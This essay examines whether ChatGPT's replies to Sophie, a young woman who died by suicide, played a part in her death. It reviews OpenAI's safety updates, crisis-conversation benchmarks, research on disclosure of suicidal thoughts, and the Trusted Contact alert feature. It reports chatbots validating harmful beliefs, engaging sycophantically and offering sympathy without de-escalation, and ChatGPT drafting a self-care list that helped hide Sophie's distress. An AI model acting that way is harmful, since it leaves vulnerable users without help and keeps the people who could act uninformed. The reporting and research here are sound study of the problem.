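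OpenAI has since tried to make ChatGPT take more account of the situation. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that an ordinary-looking request can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. A separate model now writes short notes about such signs, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time and ChatGPT can use in later conversations if there is a serious safety concern. The notes might help with a request like Sophie's for a final note. It is less obvious what ChatGPT should do about a self-care list, since refusing to suggest healthy habits to a depressed person would be absurd. It could write the list and ask whether her parents know how she is really doing.

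### OpenAI's results on long conversations

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) eight days after Reiley's essay appeared, on the day the Raines sued. In it, the company acknowledged that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly recommend a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards many messages later.

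This resembles what happened with the note, but Chatterjee does not report how far apart the three requests were. The 1,800 pages could also be many shorter conversations instead of one very long one. Reiley told Hepburn that, in her experience, chatbots' safeguards weaken as an interaction gets longer. Hepburn had seen ChatGPT's voice mode fail immediately, giving her no crisis resources when she used explicit suicidal language, although the text version consistently gave them.

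In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 scored 91% for compliance with the company's desired behaviour in an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the August version. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers than with GPT-4o, one of the models available to Sophie. They agreed on 71 to 77% of their ratings of mental health replies. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in long conversations. However, the long-conversation results it illustrated involve requests for self-harm instructions, and a model could refuse all of those without ever asking why a user was hiding her thoughts.

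Progress was uneven. In its November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI gives scores for several versions of the faster "instant" model. Between August and October, the score on self-harm instructions rose from 0.858 to 0.943, while the score on self-harm intent stayed at 0.893. GPT-5.1 scored slightly higher on self-harm intent, at 0.909.

In May 2026, OpenAI reported that considering earlier warning signs had improved safe responses on suicide and self-harm by 50% in long conversations and by 39% across separate conversations. It did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 30% to 45%, or from 60% to 90%.

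### Independent tests of crisis conversations

Mental health experts told Chatterjee that general-purpose chatbots had become much safer since Sophie's death. Two independent studies from October 2026 found large differences between products. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to play six characters in a suicidal crisis, in two versions each, with and without a suicide plan. The model held 960 conversations of 20 turns with the public versions of six chatbot products. Another model, GPT-5.4, labelled harmful behaviour in the replies, such as validating harmful beliefs or taking the place of human contact. The table gives the share of conversations with at least five such labels.

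| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful labels |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Character.AI, therapist character | 92.5% |

Even Claude and GPT-5.5 received at least one harmful label in nearly half of their conversations. Grok did badly even though it recognised the risk 85% of the time, so noticing a crisis did not ensure a safe response. The therapist character resembles Harry, but two other Character.AI characters, a best friend and a bully, scored 85.0% and 86.7%. The therapist role therefore accounts for little of the harm.

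These figures depend heavily on GPT-5.4, which may favour another OpenAI model. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the labels, but not how GPT-5.4 applied them.

The other study, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), involved clinicians more. It tested 25 models on 718 conversations. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user messages, and the clinicians also specified what a good reply should contain. The best model met 88.4% of these requirements, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. Scores were lower in conversations with several user messages (68.5%) than in those with one (74.2%). This does not show that safeguards weakened as conversations went on, because almost all the longer conversations had only three user messages, and they may have been harder.

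The median model met 85.2% of the requirements for compassion but only 46.0% of those for de-escalation, which fits Reiley's complaint about sympathy without intervention. When models fully recognised a crisis, they still left out at least one recommended resource or safety step 35.3% of the time. In a sample of 200 such conversations, 94.5% still offered some route to human help. ChatGPT's advice to Sophie was similarly incomplete. It gave her a crisis line but, by Whiteside's account, no help with telling her therapist.

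Rein and colleagues also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make one Gemini model fail. They found sycophantic engagement in 15 of them. Because the testers were trying to provoke failures, that rate doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter them.

The researchers wanted to measure how replies changed from turn to turn, but gave up because clinicians could not agree on the individual turns. Their agreement was about 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.64 on the final replies. Other clinicians who read Sophie's log might therefore disagree with Whiteside, and with each other, about where ChatGPT went wrong.

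## Whether confiding in a chatbot replaces telling people, and whether alerts would help

Even if clinicians agreed on where ChatGPT went wrong, Reiley's claim would hold only if some of what Sophie typed to Harry would otherwise have reached a person who could act on it. Reiley told NPR that without ChatGPT, Sophie would probably have had "more spillover into her relationships with real people".

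Spillover is broader than disclosure. Sophie could have stuck to her decision to tell nobody and still have broken down at dinner or worried a friend with a bleak remark. This makes the counterfactual more plausible but harder to test, because researchers usually ask people what they told others and seldom ask what others noticed.

### Secrecy before chatbots

Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker at the University of Denver who specialises in helping suicidal people, answered Reiley's essay within days. In Speaking of Suicide's *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025), she called it "unfair to blame ChatGPT for Sophie's secrecy". Freedenthal hid her own suicidal thoughts from her parents at 25, long before chatbots, hoping they would not blame themselves if she died. She also quotes an 1865 medical study describing patients who stopped voicing such thoughts because doing so got them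 watched. She argues that people have always confided in diaries, unsent letters and prayers, and that AI is only the newest place to do it.

Freedenthal concedes that a diary doesn't reply. A reply can give someone the relief of being heard, which is one reason people talk to each other. A diary could not have drafted the self-care list that reassured Sophie's parents, but it also would not have given her a crisis line. Sophie's journals held no explanation of her death, so ChatGPT evidently led her to disclose things she had not written there. That favours Reiley's view that a chatbot differs from a diary, but it leaves open whether Sophie would otherwise have told a person, written those things down, or kept them to herself.

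Research mostly from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 supports Freedenthal's point that secrecy is common. Hallford and colleagues (2023), in *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours*, pooled 94 studies of 1,044,629 people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and estimated that 45.9% had told someone. The studies varied so much that a new one could plausibly find a rate from 12% to 82%. Removing outliers hardly changed the estimate but narrowed that range to 36% to 56%. Disclosure was less common among people who had died by suicide than in community samples.

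Many people also keep suicidal thoughts from the professionals treating them. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, surveyed two online samples of American adults in 2015, one of 2,011 people and one of 2,499 people aged 50 or over. Among those who had had suicidal thoughts, 37.8% of the first sample and 37.0% of the second had at some point avoided telling a clinician. (Freedenthal gives a figure of 48%, which may be the 47.5% of the first sample who had withheld at least one of four problems: depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse or sexual assault.)

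For *Non-disclosing youth* (2022), McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues surveyed 513 people in Australia aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional in the past year. Of these, 39% had never told the professional about the thoughts, and 16.1% had told nobody. Most of those who had not told the professional had therefore told someone else. The sample was young, mostly female and recruited through Facebook, and some participants may not have been suicidal while they were in treatment.

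These rates make it risky to infer from Sophie's silence that ChatGPT caused it. At these rates, 46 of 100 suicidal people would tell someone and 54 would not. If all 100 used a chatbot that led 6 of the 46 to stay silent and prompted nobody to speak, 60 people would be silent, and the chatbot would account for one in ten of them. Even if it silenced all 46, it would account for fewer than half of the 100 silences. These rates and a user's silence are therefore never enough to conclude that the chatbot was probably the reason.

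Reiley knows more than that about her daughter. Sophie was close to her parents and called them in December, which suggests she was more likely than most to turn to someone. Hallford and colleagues would have counted her as having disclosed because of that call. Reiley's complaint is that Sophie disclosed too little and then hid the rest, which a yes-or-no question about disclosure can't capture. Levy and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their surveys, which could not show whether a patient had admitted to mild suicidal thoughts while planning suicide. The base rates therefore weaken the inference from one case but don't refute it.

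### What chatbot users tell other people

To find out whether chatbots replace human confidants, researchers would have to compare what people tell others with and without a chatbot, ideally by randomly assigning who uses one or by following people over time. Four studies published in 2026 address parts of the question, but none is designed this way.

For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. They found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and that 63.3% of these users had told nobody they did so. The question was about disclosing chatbot use, not distress, so the 63.3% could include a teenager who told her mother everything about a bad week but never mentioned asking ChatGPT about it. Those who had recently discussed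 their mental health with a physician had 1.89 times the odds of having used a chatbot for advice, and were no more or less likely to have told someone about it.

Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, came closest to measuring whether AI replaces human help. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,805 American adults aged 18 to 49, about 35% of whom used AI for mental health support at least weekly. They asked the 511 users who had ever seen a mental health professional whether they had gone less or more often since starting to use AI.

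| AI users who had ever seen a professional | Number | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 511 | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |
| Currently seeing one | 172 | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| Saw one only in the past | 339 | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Heavy AI users | 83 | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| Lighter AI users | 428 | 24.1% | 61.2% | 14.7% |

Of the 145 people who reported fewer visits, 118 no longer saw a professional. Some would probably have stopped anyway because they had finished therapy, run out of money or moved. The result for heavy users is more worrying, and people with suicidal thoughts had 2.42 times the odds of being heavy users. But losing a therapist may also lead someone to use a chatbot heavily, and a single survey can't show which came first. Counting appointments would also have missed Sophie's problem, because she had a therapist but was not telling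 her the truth.

If chatbots generally replaced people, those most willing to confide in one might be least willing to confide in anyone else. Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, found little sign of this among 58 people with clinically significant depression or anxiety. Participants were less inclined to take suicidal thoughts to a chatbot than to friends, family or professionals, and their willingness to use a chatbot was unrelated to their willingness to seek help from informal or formal sources as a whole. After the researchers adjusted for how likely people were to seek help in general, those more willing to tell a chatbot were less willing to tell friends but more willing to tell a partner. With only 58 people, either result could be due to chance. These are also correlations between intentions, and what people intend to tell someone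 can differ greatly from what they do tell them, as it did with Sophie.

In the fourth study, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) examined why people choose a chatbot. They analysed 230 Reddit posts and used them to design a survey of 202 American adults. All the respondents had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support, and about half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The most common reason for turning to AI instead of a person, given by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry anyone. Only 30.7% said they could not afford professional help, and 71.3% were already in therapy or on psychiatric medication. Sophie resembles many of these people. She had a therapist and attentive parents, and she dreaded what her death would do to her family.

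AI was the only support for 16.3% of participants, and 70% of that group reported suicidal thoughts in the past year. This could mean that chatbots replace human help or that isolated people have nobody else, and Varadarajan and colleagues say their data cannot show which. They found that people whose chatbot behaved like a therapist were somewhat more likely to use it in place of human support, and that promises of confidentiality were associated with greater reliance on AI. Sophie's persona prompt included instructions for both, but people who want to avoid others may be more likely to ask for these things.

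The same study is relevant to the advice ChatGPT gave Sophie, because participants whose chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support were no more likely to report contacting a professional or a trusted person afterwards. Those whose chatbot had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of contacting a trusted person. This is also a correlation, based on participants' memories of the past year, but it gives some support to Ursula Whiteside's view that ChatGPT should have helped Sophie talk to someone she already knew.

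### People who say a chatbot kept them alive

A widow who commented on Freedenthal's first post had started using ChatGPT to sort out her late husband's estate, and she confided in it when she later became suicidal herself. "It saved my life", she wrote, because she could say what she felt without anyone calling the police. Freedenthal collected more accounts in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), including one from a software engineer who had confided in nobody else. When she showed ChatGPT her reasons for dying, it disputed them one by one, using what she had told it in earlier conversations. Reiley wanted this kind of pushback from Harry, which was also ChatGPT.

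Jess Miers, who teaches law at the University of Akron, and Ray Yeh, a law student there, cite more systematic evidence in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*. In a study of more than 1,000 users of the companion chatbot Replika, 30 said it had helped them avoid suicide. Freedenthal cites what is probably the same study and adds that the participants said this without being asked about suicide.

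These people, like Reiley, can't check their claims about what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone who survived a terrible night talking to ChatGPT might also have survived it alone, or called a sister. Anyone who died because a chatbot failed them is missing from such accounts. Still, the accounts undermine the assumption that each conversation with a chatbot replaces one with a person. The widow, who described herself as totally isolated, might otherwise have talked to no one.

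### Whether alerts would silence people

Reiley's preferred remedy is to bring in a person who can intervene, as a human therapist would have to do if a patient gave a date for suicide.

The difficulty with alerts is that people often conceal suicidal thoughts because they fear what others will do. *When the clinician becomes the manager* (Strobel, 2026) describes an earlier study of psychotherapy clients. Of those who had concealed suicidal thoughts, 70% feared practical consequences, chiefly being hospitalised against their will, and nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller. In the Australian survey, worry about confidentiality was the most common reason for not telling a clinician. An alert could also embarrass people, and Levy and colleagues found that embarrassment was the leading reason for withholding serious problems from clinicians. It would also worry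 the people whom many chatbot users are trying not to burden.

Reiley is aware of part of this problem. If Sophie feared being committed, as her mother suspects, she might have held back from Harry too if she had known it could report her. Strobel also proposes that patients who feel controlled may stay in treatment, complete their safety plans and appear cooperative while hiding their intent. This sounds much like Sophie's last weeks, but Strobel offers it as a prediction for others to test.

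Freedenthal expects that if ChatGPT started notifying the police, hotline staff or others, "far fewer suicidal people will confide in it". She would rather they confided in a safe chatbot than in nobody. In her later post, she proposed that AI companies employ mental health professionals who could take over a conversation when a suicidal user intends to act soon. This would give the user trained help without first involving the police or the user's family.

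Miers and Yeh worry more about the law. They argue that if courts hold companies liable for suicides that follow a chat, the companies will protect themselves by pushing the 988 line at any mention of distress or by ending the conversation, and users will stop opening up. They want lawmakers to consider shielding companies from liability, and to avoid extending to chatbots the reporting duties that already deter people from seeking help. Their reasoning about incentives is plausible, but shielding companies would also remove one of the few pressures on them to fix dangerous chatbot behaviour.

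Nobody in this dispute has measured how many people would stop confiding in a chatbot if it could send alerts, but a study by Varadarajan and colleagues gives a hint. They asked participants to rank six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves, and scored how strongly each person preferred crisis resources or a human handover to further conversation. The preference was weakest among the people in most danger. The score was 1.30 for people without suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 for those with them, and 0.07 for those with two or more signs of high risk. Escalation might still protect people at high risk, since a suicidal person may object to something that saves their life.

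Much of the disagreement is about what suicidal people would do if they stopped confiding in ChatGPT. Freedenthal counts stopping as a loss, because they may then tell no one. On Reiley's account, some would turn to a friend or a parent instead, so discouraging them from using the chatbot could even help. How much harm alerts would do therefore depends on how often chatbots replace human confidants, which the available studies can't establish.

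### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

Until 2026, OpenAI's alerts covered only teenagers, whose parents could link their accounts and receive a warning if the child seemed to be in acute distress. For adults, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the policy as "Treat our adult users like adults". On 7 May 2026 the company extended alerts to adults who choose them, in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The feature works as follows:

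1. The user opens ChatGPT's settings and nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. Until that person accepts, the feature is inactive.
2. Automated systems monitor the user's conversations for talk of suicide or self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
3. If they detect it, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation first.
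4. A small team of trained reviewers examines the situation. OpenAI aims to complete this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that suicide came up in a worrying way and asking them to check in. OpenAI does not share the chat itself.

OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, adds that the feature works only on personal accounts and that messages can now also be sent by WhatsApp. It warns users against relying on the feature alone, because the feature is not an emergency service and the contact may be unavailable.

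This design addresses some of Freedenthal's concerns. The user chooses the contact and knows in advance that an alert may be sent. The alert goes to a friend or relative instead of the police, and the details stay private. But the same choices limit whom it can help. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins told NPR that it was a small step in the right direction. She said that users can open another account without a contact, and that a friend who declines the invitation could add to a vulnerable person's distress. She also objected that the feature puts the responsibility back on the user, and wanted trained people from services such as 988 to be able to join the conversation.

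Users may not know the feature exists. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), a producer set up a new account and never saw the feature mentioned. When she asked ChatGPT's voice mode about it, the chatbot at first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature did not yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. Wilcox would offer it to everyone before an emergency. Whiteside found it simple to set up, but thought it might be harder for someone very upset. People in her support groups had asked for something like it. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted it would attract people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts.

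OpenAI reports "good adoption" but has published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many alerts it sends or how often they are accurate. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, or 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million users. If just 1% of them had a trusted contact, the reviewers could have to assess 13,500 people a week, or about 80 an hour.

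Sophie probably would not have chosen someone to receive alerts in the autumn of 2024, when she was confiding in Harry and had not yet told her parents that she was suicidal. She might have done so after the December call, because her parents could have asked her to name one of them. They would then have learned from an alert in January that she was still in danger. It is impossible to know whether she would have agreed, or whether she would have kept writing as freely in the same account.

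### What the law requires

Reiley also wants regulation. She has often heard that a sandwich in New York City is more tightly regulated than an AI chatbot, which she calls a little hyperbolic "but it's pretty apt". Miers and Yeh describe California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026 and requires chatbot providers to have a protocol for responding to suicidal ideation, such as directing users to crisis lines. The protocol must cover users of any age, including adults like Sophie, but the law's break reminders and restrictions on sexual content protect only minors. New York, where Sophie was living when she died, has required a similar protocol since November 2025, also without an age limit.

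Both laws target companion chatbots, so it is less certain how far they apply to a general-purpose product like ChatGPT. Neither requires a company to alert a relative or a friend. They mainly require the chatbot to refer a suicidal user to crisis services, and ChatGPT had already given Sophie the 988 number.
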